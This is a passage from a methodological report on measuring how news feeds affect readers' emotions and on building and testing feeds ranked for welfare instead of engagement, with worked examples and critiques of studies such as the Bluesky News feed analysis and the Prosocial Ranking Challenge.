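The best evidence on that variation comes from *iNews* (Hu and Collier, 2025), a dataset built from Facebook posts by major British news outlets around the 2024 general election. 291 people across the UK each viewed screenshots of about 50 posts and rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were on seven-point scales. Each of the 2,899 posts received about five ratings.

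On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, readers agreed moderately on how pleasant a post felt (0.47) but hardly at all on how intense the feeling was (0.15). The post explained only 13% of the variation in intensity. Adding 47 facts about the reader, including age, politics and personality, raised this to 29%, and allowing for every stable difference between readers raised it only to 32%. The remaining two thirds must come from how individual readers reacted to individual stories, or from noise.

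These figures indicate how many readers a tester needs for each post. If the post explains a share r of the variation in single ratings, the average of k readers' ratings has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.13, five readers give a reliability of 0.43, and it takes about 27 to reach 0.8. For pleasantness, if we treat the agreement score of 0.47 as a rough value of r, five readers are enough to reach 0.8. A platform could therefore label posts fairly reliably as unpleasant for the average reader, but it would struggle to predict which posts will upset a particular reader.

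Even when given 32 of a person's earlier ratings, the best 2024 language model that Hu and Collier tested predicted the exact intensity only 44% of the time. In a small pilot, people who saw full screenshots reported less pleasant feelings (3.0 out of 7) than people who saw only the headlines (3.4), so a label based on text alone may miss some of a post's effect.

### Mood over days and weeks

Negative feelings about a headline may fade within an hour. In *Negative affect mediates the association between negative news exposure and eye-tracking measures*, 42 students watched 15 minutes of negative news on one visit and other news on another, in random order. Negative news increased their negative affect, but they reported it right after the clips, so the study did not measure how long the feeling lasted.

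Researchers track feelings in daily life by sending people surveys during the day. For *The Mental Health Impact of Daily News Exposure During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, participants received six short surveys a day for eight weeks. In five of them, sent at random times, participants rated how strongly they felt various emotions "right now" from 0 to 10. In the last, sent at night, they reported how often they had seen news about the coronavirus that day.

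People answering prompts don't have to remember how they felt earlier, and a tester with access to the feed's logs can match each answer to the items the reader has just seen. But that schedule requires 336 surveys per person. Many people would drop out of a feed experiment that used it, and those who feel worst may be the first to stop answering.

Standard mood scales are cheaper, but they may not measure the outcome a tester has chosen. *Irregularity in Daily Activities Predicts Depression via Reduced Perceived Control* uses the negative half of a common scale called PANAS, on which people rate how irritable, distressed, ashamed, upset, nervous, guilty, scared, hostile, jittery and afraid they feel. It doesn't include sadness, so a tester who wants to measure that has to ask about it separately.

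*Using positive imagination to reduce negativity in information processing and hesitant attitudes* used the PHQ-4 with parents. Its four questions cover low mood, loss of interest, nervousness and worry, but not anger. They ask about the past two weeks, so if readers answer them one week after their feed changes, half of that period covers the time before the change.

### What Bluesky users wrote after finding the news

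Since surveys are expensive, some researchers try to infer mood from what people write. Pal and colleagues did this to study Bluesky's News feed, which lists headlines from established news organisations, newest first. They matched 81,345 people who had used the feed with 83,711 who had used other feeds but never engaged with this one, although their methods section swaps the two numbers. People counted as users if they had bookmarked the feed, or had liked, reposted, quoted, commented on or posted an item in it.

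The researchers matched people on their activity, vocabulary and apparent distress over at least 30 days before they first used the News feed. They then ran each person's later posts through classifiers, programs that score how closely a text resembles posts about topics such as depression and anxiety. They also counted emotional words.

| Measure | News users | Others | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
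| Language of depression | 0.74 | 0.49 | +0.86 |
| Language of anxiety | 0.55 | 0.41 | +0.47 |
| Language of stress | 0.66 | 0.51 | +0.46 |
| Language of loneliness | 0.20 | 0.34 | −0.70 |
| Angry words per 100 words | 0.77 | 0.47 | +0.21 |
| Sad words per 100 words | 0.30 | 0.22 | +0.09 |

Pal and colleagues conclude that everyday news strains people emotionally while connecting them with others. The size of the effect is a reason for doubt. A 0.86 SD rise in depression from a list of headlines would be nearly ten times the gain in well-being that people got from leaving Facebook. It is also odd that the language of depression increased so much when sad words increased so little.

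The classifiers may explain the discrepancy. Researchers built them using posts from Reddit forums such as r/depression and r/lonely, and posts from outside mental-health forums for comparison. A program can tell the two groups of posts apart without detecting anyone's mood. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) cites research in which models trained on mental-health forums relied on words such as "depressed" and "anxious".

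Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested a model of this kind on real patients. They trained it to recognise Twitter followers of a schizophrenia support organisation. On a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it reached 0.95 with other followers but only 0.20 with diagnosed patients and healthy volunteers. The final test had just 29 people and concerned a different illness, so it doesn't prove that the Bluesky classifiers fail. But Pal and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that such methods are valid, even though it found the opposite.

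Classifiers make further errors when they are used on a new platform. In Pall and Yadav (2026), *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, mental-health classifiers scored about 0.98 on familiar data but about 0.60 on Twitter. Some of that drop may be because the test counted angry tweets as signs of stress.

People who follow the news also write about wars, layoffs and trials. Someone who posts that a famine is getting worse uses grim language but may feel no worse than usual. The Bluesky data fit this explanation well. After finding the News feed, users wrote "I" and "me", which are known markers of depression, slightly less often than the comparison group, and words such as "they" almost twice as often. Posts about public events would also resemble posts on r/lonely less, so a change of subject could explain both the rise in apparent depression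 and the fall in apparent loneliness.

People's writing can still carry some information about how they feel. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, compared young adults' Facebook posts with the feelings they reported when prompted during the day. Counts of emotional words did not track those feelings, but ratings by human judges who read the posts did. *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* reports low to moderate correlations between the sentiment of a person's posts and their answers to emotion questionnaires.

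The other main problem, which better classifiers would not fix, is that people chose whether to use the News feed. Matching makes the groups alike in the weeks before people start using it, but someone may turn to the news because war has broken out where their family lives, or because they have lost their job and have time to read. Either event could change their mood and their posts. Apparent distress was highest straight after people found the feed and then eased. We would expect this pattern if the news upset them, but also if a major event had brought them to the feed and they were posting about it.

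The comparison also leaves out silent readers, because the researchers dropped everyone who did not post afterwards. Commenting on a news item was one way to qualify for the news group, so that group was bound to contain more people who comment.

In contrast, another observational study, *Examining the Association Between Internet Use and Perceived Stress in Adults*, found that people who spent more time on news reported less stress. It combined people's browsing records with questionnaires. Its researchers suggest that stressed people may avoid the news. Neither study can separate the effects of news from differences in who chooses to read it, and neither compares two ways of ranking.

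### Checking a measure before using it

A tester can find most of these faults in advance, at far less cost than running an experiment with a bad measure:

1. Write down exactly what the measure should capture: the truth of items or of beliefs, and the emotion in a text, a reader's reaction to it, or mood over a stated period.
2. Compare it with a direct measure in the same people on the same platform. For a distress classifier, that means giving a few hundred users a mood scale. If the two disagree, local data may help: Pall and Yadav raised their models' average score by 0.22 after retraining them on a few hundred posts from the new platform.
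3. Try it where it should find nothing. A classifier that detects depression in news agency reports is responding to the subject matter.
4. Try it where it should find something, for instance by showing volunteers 15 minutes of bad news and checking that a mood scale responds.
5. Measure its errors separately in each feed, and for local outlets, minority languages and supporters of different parties.
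6. Repeat the measurement to see how much of it is noise, then work out how many readers the experiment needs.

Using a measure to rank the feed is riskier than using it to judge the result, because ranking favours items that the measure overrates. Suppose a model's "calmness" scores correlate at 0.5 with how calm readers feel. On typical assumptions, items that score 2 standard deviations above average will be only about 1 standard deviation above average in how calm readers feel. Publishers can widen the gap by learning which words raise the score. If a credibility model underrates local newspapers, ranking by its scores also hides their reporting from readers, whereas using the scores only for evaluation would just distort a statistic.

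A team that ranks news by predicted sentiment should evaluate the feed with a measure the ranking didn't use, such as readers' answers to prompts during the day about how they feel. *Improving News Recommendations through Hybrid Sentiment Modelling and Reinforcement Learning* (Kingenga and Wa Nkongolo, 2026) describes a system that recommends BBC articles based on sentiment estimated from four word lists. The paper tests those recommendations against sentiment labels from the same combination of word lists. Because this test is circular, even a perfect score wouldn't show that the recommendations made readers feel better.

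## Building a feed ranked for welfare

To rank stories by welfare, a platform has to predict how each story will affect a reader before the reader sees it. It also has to decide how much that prediction counts against predicted engagement. The simplest way to combine the two is a weighted average:

S = (1 − λ)e + λw

Here e is the story's predicted engagement, w is its predicted welfare, and λ is the share of the weight given to welfare. At λ = 0 the feed ranks by engagement alone, and at λ = 1 by welfare alone.

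### Choosing among five stories

Suppose a page has room for two of these five invented stories.

| Story | e | w | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.3 | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Clickbait | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Local service story | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Investigation | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| War report | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

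The page would then look like this:

| λ | Top two stories | Total engagement | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Outrage, clickbait | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | Outrage, local service story | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | Investigation, local service story | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.3 adds 0.6 to welfare and lowers engagement by 0.2. Raising it further to 0.5 adds another 0.6 to welfare but lowers engagement by 0.4, twice as much as the first step. Dropping clickbait loses the least engagement for the welfare gained, because clickbait is only slightly more engaging than the local service story and much worse for readers.

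The top two stories change only when λ passes 0.25 and 0.4. A team that compares 0.3 with 0.35 will see the same two and might wrongly conclude that the weight has no effect.

No value of λ selects the outrage story together with the investigation, although that pair gives 1.4 of engagement and 1.0 of welfare. A team that needs welfare of at least 1.0 can find this pair by setting that minimum and choosing the most engaging pair that meets it. This reduces engagement by 0.3 compared with the pure engagement feed, whereas raising λ until welfare passes 1.0 reduces it by 0.6.

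The war report doesn't reach the top two at any λ, because the local service story beats it on both engagement and welfare. The war report's welfare score is 0.9 for accuracy minus 0.4 for bad feeling. The outrage story scores 0.5 minus 0.3, and the other three have no deduction. If the team drops the deductions, the war report enters the top two once λ passes 0.5 and ranks first at λ = 1. As with the hospital report in the earlier example, its rank depends on how much bad feeling counts.

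### Predicting survey answers

The most developed way to estimate w is to predict what a reader would say in an item-level survey. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the steps for a short-video feed:

1. Ask a random sample of viewers how well the video they have just seen matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. Weight the answers to correct for the fact that some kinds of people respond more often than others.
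3. Convert the answers to yes or no, and train a small model to predict them. Its inputs include the main system's existing predictions, such as whether the viewer will like or share the video.
4. Add the predicted answer to the value function, so that videos with high predictions move up and those with low ones move down.

The model classified 71.5% of videos correctly, compared with 59.5% for the rule it replaced. When it classified a video as matching a viewer's interests, it was correct 63% of the time.

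A platform can limit the damage from such errors by acting only on confident predictions. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, gives a formula for this. A video gets a fixed bonus if its predicted chance of a favourable answer is above 0.76, and a penalty if the chance is below 0.38. The penalty grows as the chance falls. Between the two limits, the score stays the same. The researchers chose the upper limit so that 80% of promoted videos would deserve promotion, but accepted 60% for demotions. About two in five demotions are therefore mistakes, although videos just under the lower limit lose very little.

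Their survey asked how likely people were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had seen, so this system is designed for retention. Adding the answers to a model that predicted who would return the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%, while adding answers to "Was this video worth your time?" did not improve it. A company that chooses survey questions by how well they predict return visits would therefore drop the one closer to welfare.

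Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already used item-level surveys in ranking, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds the practice "far from pervasive". The workshop mostly involved very large companies, which can collect enough survey answers.

### Quality scores and predicted emotion

A quality score takes less work to produce than a survey prediction because the same score applies to every reader. The platform multiplies the score by a weight and adds the result to the value function. Cunningham and colleagues describe scores that come from paid raters, models trained on people's labels, or fixed rules. Facebook has used rules based on how much traffic a website attracts and how central it is in the web of links between sites. Publishers find these signals hard to fake, but a good new local paper will score badly because it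 has few links and little traffic.

A platform can also remove an engagement term without measuring welfare. In 2021, Facebook stopped counting predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. If those two predictions contributed 0.5 of the outrage story's 0.9 engagement score, removing them would lower the score to 0.4, below the investigation's.

The formula subtracts predicted emotion. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which reports the field experiment mentioned earlier, gives the fullest public account of building feeds ranked for welfare. Participants installed a browser extension that took the first 30 to 50 items from their Facebook, X or Reddit feed and sent them to the researchers' server. The server reordered, removed or added posts before the page appeared.

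One of the five feeds ranked posts using Perspective, a Google tool that scores text. The feed took each post's average score for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and subtracted its average for qualities such as insult, moral outrage and alienation. This moved a typical post by about 30% of the list's length. The formula didn't include engagement, but engagement still mattered because each platform had already chosen the 30 to 50 items to be ranked.

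Other designs try to respond to the reader's mood. In *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025) propose ranking by engagement until a user has been in a negative state for three days. A second program, rewarded for the user's emotional recovery as well as engagement, then takes over. They developed the system on 1,000 simulated users.

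A system that considers emotion may still optimize for engagement. The BBC recommender that Kingenga and Wa Nkongolo built chooses between positive, neutral and negative stories, but it learns from signals such as clicks and reading time. If readers click more on negative stories, it will learn to recommend those.

### Approval across political divides

Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Sparkable, a non-profit social network, gives more visibility to posts with high ratings from users who disagreed about other topics. This method needs ratings from both sides, which a breaking news story doesn't have yet.

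For one of their feeds, Stray and colleagues replaced those ratings with predictions from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. It rated from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging a post would be to an average Republican and, separately, to an average Democrat. A post qualified if both ratings were at least 3, and its score was the lower of the two. The system then replaced political posts in people's feeds with qualifying posts from a list of news media, civil society groups and politicians.

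Using the lower rating prevents one side's enthusiasm from outweighing the other's dislike, but it favours posts that nobody minds. The feed excludes a fair report on an election ruling if one party's supporters would rate it 5 and the other's would rate it 2, but it includes a post that both would rate 3.

The researchers did not systematically check the guesses against real people's opinions. From mid-November 2024, they also filtered out city and state politics to keep the feed nationally relevant, though a feed meant to keep people informed might need those stories.

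### Adding news and writing down the aim

Reordering can't help readers whose feeds contain no news, so Stray and colleagues built a feed that inserted it. They sampled posts from across the political spectrum, using 95 outlets that the news-rating organisations NewsGuard and Ad Fontes both listed as highly reliable. The system refreshed its stock of posts every three hours. It matched posts to the topics in each person's history and added enough to bring news up to as much as 15% of the feed. An inserted story pushes other posts down the page, so its benefit depends on what the reader would otherwise have seen.

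With a language model, a designer can describe the aim in words instead of training a new classifier. For a feed meant to challenge political stereotypes, the team wrote one long prompt to ask GPT-4o whether a post was "ideologically surprising". The prompt included examples, such as Texas producing more solar energy than California. The model also scored each post for outrage, pessimism, frivolity and other qualities, and the team set the cut-offs by reading posts with different scores. The system replaced the most political fifth of each feed with posts that passed, alternating between liberal and conservative ones.

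GPT-4o did this scoring in advance, and when someone opened the page, a faster classifier decided which posts to replace. The scoring program failed for 16 days in January 2025, and the feed kept showing posts more than three days old. A news app would need a safer fallback, such as its ordinary ranking.

Designers can also let readers choose what their feeds are ranked for. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a system by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people reorder their feeds live by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness.

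### Feeds that readers describe themselves

Bonsai goes further and lets people describe the whole feed in their own words. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Bonsai*, built it for Bluesky. It works in four stages:

1. **Planning.** The reader describes the feed they want. A language model suggests sources and lists what to include or limit, and the reader can edit all of it.
2. **Sourcing.** The system collects recent posts from the chosen accounts, feeds, hashtags and searches, and checks for new ones every 30 minutes.
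3. **Curating.** GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 10 against the reader's instructions. Posts that the reader strongly prefers get 8 to 10, and those the reader never wants to see get 0 and disappear.
4. **Ranking.** The system orders the posts by relevance, recency and popularity, and the reader chooses how much each counts.

Popularity here is the number of likes plus three times the reposts and twice the replies. A reader who chooses the "Trending" setting therefore brings other people's engagement back into the ranking.

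Fifteen people, all but one of them academics, used Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Seven annotators compared posts from 14 of the feeds with those feeds' instructions. They judged 70% of the posts relevant and 16% not relevant, and said that 7% should have been excluded. Several participants appreciated being able to "like" a friend's post without worrying that they would get more of the same.

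Four of the 15 participants put considerable effort into maintaining their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five were content with their first feed and changed little. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either gave it up or built another. Active Bluesky users who volunteer for a study are probably more patient than most news readers, so upkeep is likely to be a bigger obstacle for the general public.

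### How these feeds fail

**The proxy stops tracking welfare.** Suppose the team in the five-story example sets λ at 0.6, and the investigation and the local service story rank highest. The clickbait publisher then learns to write in a style that the welfare model scores highly. Its story's predicted welfare rises from 0.1 to 0.9, while the story's real effect on readers stays the same. The clickbait story now ranks first and the investigation second.

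| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total engagement | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Predicted welfare | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Actual welfare | 1.5 | 0.9 |

Both of the numbers the team can see have improved, so it would probably consider the ranking a success. To notice the failure, it has to keep surveying readers about the stories at the top of the feed and compare their answers with the model's predictions. It should do the same for a random sample of stories that the ranking did not favour. If the predictions are too high only at the top, the ranking is selecting stories that the model overrates.

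The best evidence for this pattern in Cunningham and colleagues' review concerns engagement, not a welfare measure. An internal Facebook analysis found that users considered posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% to 2%, "good for the world" less often than the average post, and bad for it more often.

A proxy for welfare can also be wrong from the start. Jain and colleagues label users "stressed" if they scroll a lot and watch little, and "happy" if they interact often and watch consistently. Because both labels measure engagement, a feed that gets people to watch more would count as relieving their stress, even if they felt worse. Comparing the labels with users' scores on a mood scale would expose the problem.

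A model with too few answers to learn from tends to predict close to the average welfare for every story. The average for the five stories is 0.46, and if the model predicts that for all of them, the feed keeps its engagement order at every λ below 1. If its predictions differ from the average by only a quarter as much as they should, the local service story doesn't replace clickbait until λ reaches about 0.57, instead of 0.25. A team that set λ at 0.5 would believe it was giving welfare half the weight, but readers would see the same two stories as before.

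This failure shows when predictions bunch together and the new feed closely resembles the old one. A team should also check accuracy separately for each subject. To fix the problem, it can collect more answers where the model is least accurate. Higley and colleagues report that the POPROX newsletter team is considering paying readers to complete its surveys. Payment would bring in more answers, but it may also change which readers respond.

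**A classifier can mistake serious news for hostility.** The prompt for the stereotype feed instructed GPT-4o to mark a post as outrage if it "provokes outrage, resentment, or strong negative emotion", as a sober report of a massacre does. It also defined a post as pessimistic if it reflected a negative outlook, which describes much accurate reporting on wars and recessions. The feed excluded posts that scored 0.66 or more on either measure. Stray and colleagues don't report how much serious news this removed.

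A team can test whether the classifier mistakes upsetting facts for hostile writing by running it on news agency reports, a check that a distress classifier also needs. It can also count the serious stories in each feed. If the new feed has far fewer, the filter may be improving readers' mood by keeping bad news from them. Rewording the prompt to ask whether the author attacks or insults anyone would separate hostile writing from upsetting facts.

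**Stated preferences narrow the feed.** People asked to exclude or reduce some kind of content on 15 of the 36 Bonsai feeds. One wanted no posts containing news, politics or anything sad. Another wanted to see less of a conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt wrong writing this down because the people living through the conflict could not tune it out.

Bonsai broadened other participants' reading. One found articles from newspapers they didn't usually follow, and another discovered accounts they would never have come across otherwise. El Malki and colleagues did not measure whether feeds became narrower overall, so these remarks show only that both narrowing and broadening occur. A team can measure overall narrowing by counting the subjects and outlets each reader sees over several weeks and checking whether major events still appear. If they don't, the team can reserve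 a few places for important news, as Aftenposten's editors do by hand, although this overrides some of what readers asked for.

### Would readers choose such a feed?

Few people change how their feeds work. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that 1% to 10% of users opted out of its algorithmic feed. Prompts and more visible buttons can help, and one platform at the 2024 workshop increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold.

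Low use of an optional setting doesn't prove that people like the default. An internal Meta document from 2021, quoted in a later court case, compared two ways of offering Instagram users the option to hide like counts. Only 0.72% turned it on when it was off by default, while 35% left it on when it was on by default. Most of that 35% evidently would not have sought the option out, and they may not have cared either way. The number of people who use a welfare feed would similarly depend heavily on whether it is the default.

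Even a small amount of negative feedback can improve the ranking for everyone. Facebook users gave negative feedback only about 0.5% as often as positive reactions. But when the company used it to predict which posts people would dislike, and ranked posts accordingly, survey ratings of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%.

Readers who do choose must also be able to tell which feed is better for them. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) tested this in an online experiment with 284 Americans recruited in July 2024. Participants chose between lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10 with stated probabilities. Lotteries suit this test better than news because Schleef could measure how much risk each person would accept and then calculate which lottery was best for them.

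One algorithm ranked the lotteries by their value to the participant. The other also favoured lotteries that were cheap for an imaginary platform to provide. Participants used each for ten rounds, knowing them only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2". With the platform's algorithm, they chose lotteries worth about $0.57 less to them per round. They picked the top-ranked lottery 21% of the time with that algorithm and 45% with the other, so they did respond to the difference.

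Schleef then gave each person $1 and a slider that set their chance of getting either algorithm for ten more rounds. A 50% chance of each was free, and each percentage point towards one algorithm cost two cents. On average, people paid $0.14 for the better algorithm, which raised their chance of getting it from 50% to 57%. The amount they paid was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from it. Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers, though a platform might be able to charge for a better one.

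The result is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it seems. Only one of the last ten rounds could count towards a participant's payment, and the better algorithm was never worth its price. Everyone would have earned the most by leaving the slider in the middle, so someone who calculated perfectly would also have paid an amount unrelated to the gain. But most people were evidently not calculating this way, since on average they paid something.

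Choosing between news feeds is harder in one way, because readers can't see how accurate a story is, whereas Schleef's participants could see the odds of each lottery. It could be easier in another way, because a news app could label one feed "most clicked" and the other "most often rated worth reading", while Schleef didn't tell participants what the algorithms were for. His experiment doesn't show whether such labels would help people choose well.

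## Designing a fair test

A team that has built a welfare feed has to find out whether readers fare better with it than with an engagement feed. No reader can spend the same eight weeks with both, so the team has to estimate what would have happened with the other feed. Re-analysing old records can take an hour or two, while following thousands of people takes months. Holzleitner and colleagues point out that most research on recommender systems relies on old records and that reports of tests on live systems are scarce.

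### Replaying old logs

A platform's log records which items the platform displayed and what readers did with them, but not how readers would have reacted to the items a new ranking would have displayed instead.

*Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes a way to get a fair estimate of a new algorithm's click rate from a log of visits to Yahoo's front page. The site must have picked each story in the log at random. The method keeps only the visits in which the new algorithm would have picked the story the visitor actually saw, and measures the click rate in those. But with 20 stories to choose from, only about one visit in 20 remains.

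Most feeds favour some stories over others. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this by giving each recorded outcome a weight:

weight = chance that the new feed shows the item / chance that the old feed showed it

Suppose a page has room for one of two stories. In a log of 1,000 visits, the old feed showed a celebrity divorce on 90% of visits and a budget report on 10%. The new feed would show the divorce on 30% and the budget report on 70%.

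| Story | Times shown | Clicks | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity divorce | 900 | 180 | 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.33 | 60 |
| Budget report | 100 | 15 | 0.7 / 0.1 = 7 | 105 |

The old feed had 195 clicks, a rate of 19.5%. The estimate for the new feed is 165 clicks, or 16.5%.

That estimate is shaky because each click on the budget report counts 21 times as much as a click on the divorce story. Chance alone would typically move the report's 15 clicks up or down by three or four, and the estimate by about 2.5 percentage points. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) gives the general rule that items the old system rarely showed make the estimate unstable. If the old feed had never shown the budget report, the log would contain no clicks on it to weight.

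A platform can prepare for this by showing some items at random and recording the probabilities. Netflix does so when it tests which artwork to display for a film, according to *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026).

No weighting can recover outcomes that a click log doesn't record, such as whether a reader believed the headline or felt anxious that evening. Logged survey answers help only partly. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards* (Takahashi, Maru and Shoji, 2025) finds that replay estimates can be seriously biased when answers are missing for reasons related to the answers themselves. Kuaishou's video survey, which misses people who swipe away early, has this problem. Replay also can't show how eight weeks with a different feed would change someone's habits. It is best used to reject poor rankings before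 any reader sees them.

### Simulated readers

A simulation replaces readers with a model of their behaviour. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) builds one from Italian users' retweets of politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. One part of the model determines what each user sees, and another determines whether they retweet it. The researchers can therefore change everyone's feed at once and see whether different outlets' audiences overlap more, which a test on separate individuals would miss.

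The results depend on how accurately the model simulates users. It predicted retweets better than assuming that people would repeat the previous month's, except in March 2020, when the coronavirus outbreak hit Italy. That exception is important because how a feed ranks news may matter most during a crisis. The model also gives users no chance of retweeting an outlet that they hadn't retweeted the month before, although a new ranking might well introduce them to one. Because it models only retweets, it can't estimate changes in knowledge or mood.

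### Both rankings in one list

Interleaving mixes two rankings into one list and records which ranking's items readers prefer. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*, describe a simple version. Suppose the engagement feed would show stories a, b, c, d, e and the welfare feed would show b, c, a, f, g. A coin toss lets the engagement feed go first:

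1. The engagement feed picks a and the welfare feed picks b. Each gets credit if the reader chooses its story.
2. Both feeds now want c, so c enters the list and neither gets credit for it.
3. The engagement feed picks d and the welfare feed picks f.

Interleaving mixes choices from two rankings into one feed. Because each person sees choices from both, differences between people matter much less. Airbnb needed about a fiftieth of the traffic of an ordinary test, in which each person sees only one ranking. The two methods agreed on which ranking was better in 82% of cases, so interleaving is suitable for choosing candidates but not for making the final decision.

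An interleaving test of a welfare feed could assign credit using a survey about individual stories instead of clicks. But every reader sees stories from both feeds, so interleaving can't show which feed leaves people calmer, better informed or more likely to return. It also breaks up any feed whose stories are meant to work together, such as one that follows a war report with something lighter.

### Tests with live feeds

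To measure those outcomes, a tester has to give different people different feeds for some time. There are four main ways to do it.

| Design | Who supplies the candidate items | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | The platform, which has already selected them | Changes people's usual feeds without the company's help | Works only on desktop computers |
| Custom feed on Bluesky | The researcher | Gives full control of the ranking, including on phones | Users choose the feed and can swipe to another |
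| POPROX newsletter | The researcher, from Associated Press stories | Has subscribers who have consented to research | Few subscribers answer surveys |
| Platform's own test | The platform | Can include millions of people on all devices | The company decides what to test and publish |

Researchers can test a ranking by using a browser extension to reorder a platform's feed. In *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, a guide to running such experiments, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) warn that the platform may send the extension only highly engaging posts. This makes it easier to move bad posts down than to find good ones to move up. Researchers can insert posts from elsewhere, but that changes the pool of posts as well as the ranking. Extensions also can't change the feeds of a whole group of friends together, so the experiment misses effects that spread between them.

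Researchers can run custom feeds on Bluesky. When someone opens one, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the researcher's server, which returns a list of posts, so the researcher could randomly assign users to different rankings. Greenwood and Garg (2026) showed in *Paper Skygest* that such a feed can attract people without paying them. Their feed lists posts about academic papers and had about 1,000 users a day, although roughly half of those who tried it had largely stopped after a week. People who seek out a feed of research papers, or one ranked for welfare, probably differ from most news readers.

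**POPROX** has run its Associated Press newsletter since January 2025. An outside team supplies the ranking code and obtains ethical approval, and POPROX provides the readers, articles, click records and weekly surveys. Because the newsletter goes out by email, the code doesn't have to rank items within a fraction of a second. But readers can't scroll on for more or see what their friends think, so the results may not apply to social feeds.

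*Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives* (Sun, Zent and colleagues, 2026) used it for a five-week experiment with three groups of 40 readers. The control newsletter matched its topics to each reader's past clicks. The second also matched the day's balance of domestic and world news, and the third added headlines that a language model had rewritten to suit the reader. Each version added one component, so the researchers could separate the effects. Balancing the news brought readers' clicks about 93% closer to the Associated Press's own mix. Rewriting the headlines did not significantly change this.

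A study of this size can detect some effects on what people see and click, but effects on welfare are usually too small for it to detect. Only 28 of the 120 readers answered any survey. Even if all of them had, a comparison of two groups of 40 could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.63 SD or more. *POPROX Brings Recommender-Systems Experiments Out of the Offline Lab* gives a target of about 10,000 subscribers. With 5,000 on each of two feeds and the same response rate, a survey could reliably detect a difference as small as about 0.12 SD.

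Only the company that runs a platform can test rankings that draw on every available item and change the feed on every device. It could also change the feeds of whole clusters of connected users. However, Greenwood and Garg note that companies rarely offer partnerships to academics, and that companies' interests limit what researchers can test.

### What to compare the welfare feed with

Many experiments compare an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one, often because the platform already offers both. The results can help someone choose between the two, but they don't isolate the effect of ranking for engagement. A chronological feed usually leaves out posts from recommended accounts, gives more space to people who post often, and drops many of the penalties for low-quality posts. If its readers end up less well informed, the missing penalties may be the reason.

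The meaning of "chronological" varies. Cunningham and colleagues report that when platforms keep a group of users on a chronological feed for a long time, that feed typically still has some quality filters and rules for variety.

Past ranking also affects the comparison, because an algorithm can influence what later appears in a user's chronological feed. According to Digital Content Next's *Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds* (2026), X's algorithm led users to follow new accounts, whose posts kept appearing after they switched to the chronological feed.

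In the cleanest comparison, both groups get the same candidate items and interface, and only the value function differs. In the formula from the previous section, S = (1 − λ)e + λw, one group might get λ = 0 and the other λ = 0.5. Small differences in layout matter because a post's position strongly affects engagement. Paper Skygest's users were four times as likely to like the first post as one that never appeared above fifth place.

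The team should also use the same fixed prediction models for both feeds throughout the test. If each feed learns from its own readers' clicks, an early difference can grow for reasons unrelated to λ. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026), an audit of 250 Bluesky feeds, found that copies of the same text ranked lower in a feed when their authors had never appeared there before.

A welfare feed that needs extra news stories requires four groups:

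| | Engagement ranking | Welfare ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Usual items | Group A | Group B |
| Usual items plus extra news | Group C | Group D |

The difference between A and B is the effect of the ranking, and the difference between A and C is the effect of the extra stories. If C's readers learn as much as D's, the feed needed more news and the new ranking added nothing to what readers learned.

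A company deciding whether to switch also needs a test group that stays on its current feed. That feed may be harder to beat than pure engagement ranking because it already penalizes clickbait.

### How many readers the test needs

The number of readers depends on the size of the effect. With n people in each of two groups, the difference between their averages has a standard error, or typical chance error, of about √(2/n) SD. For the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, the effect, d, has to be 2.8 times the standard error. Solving for n gives

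n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

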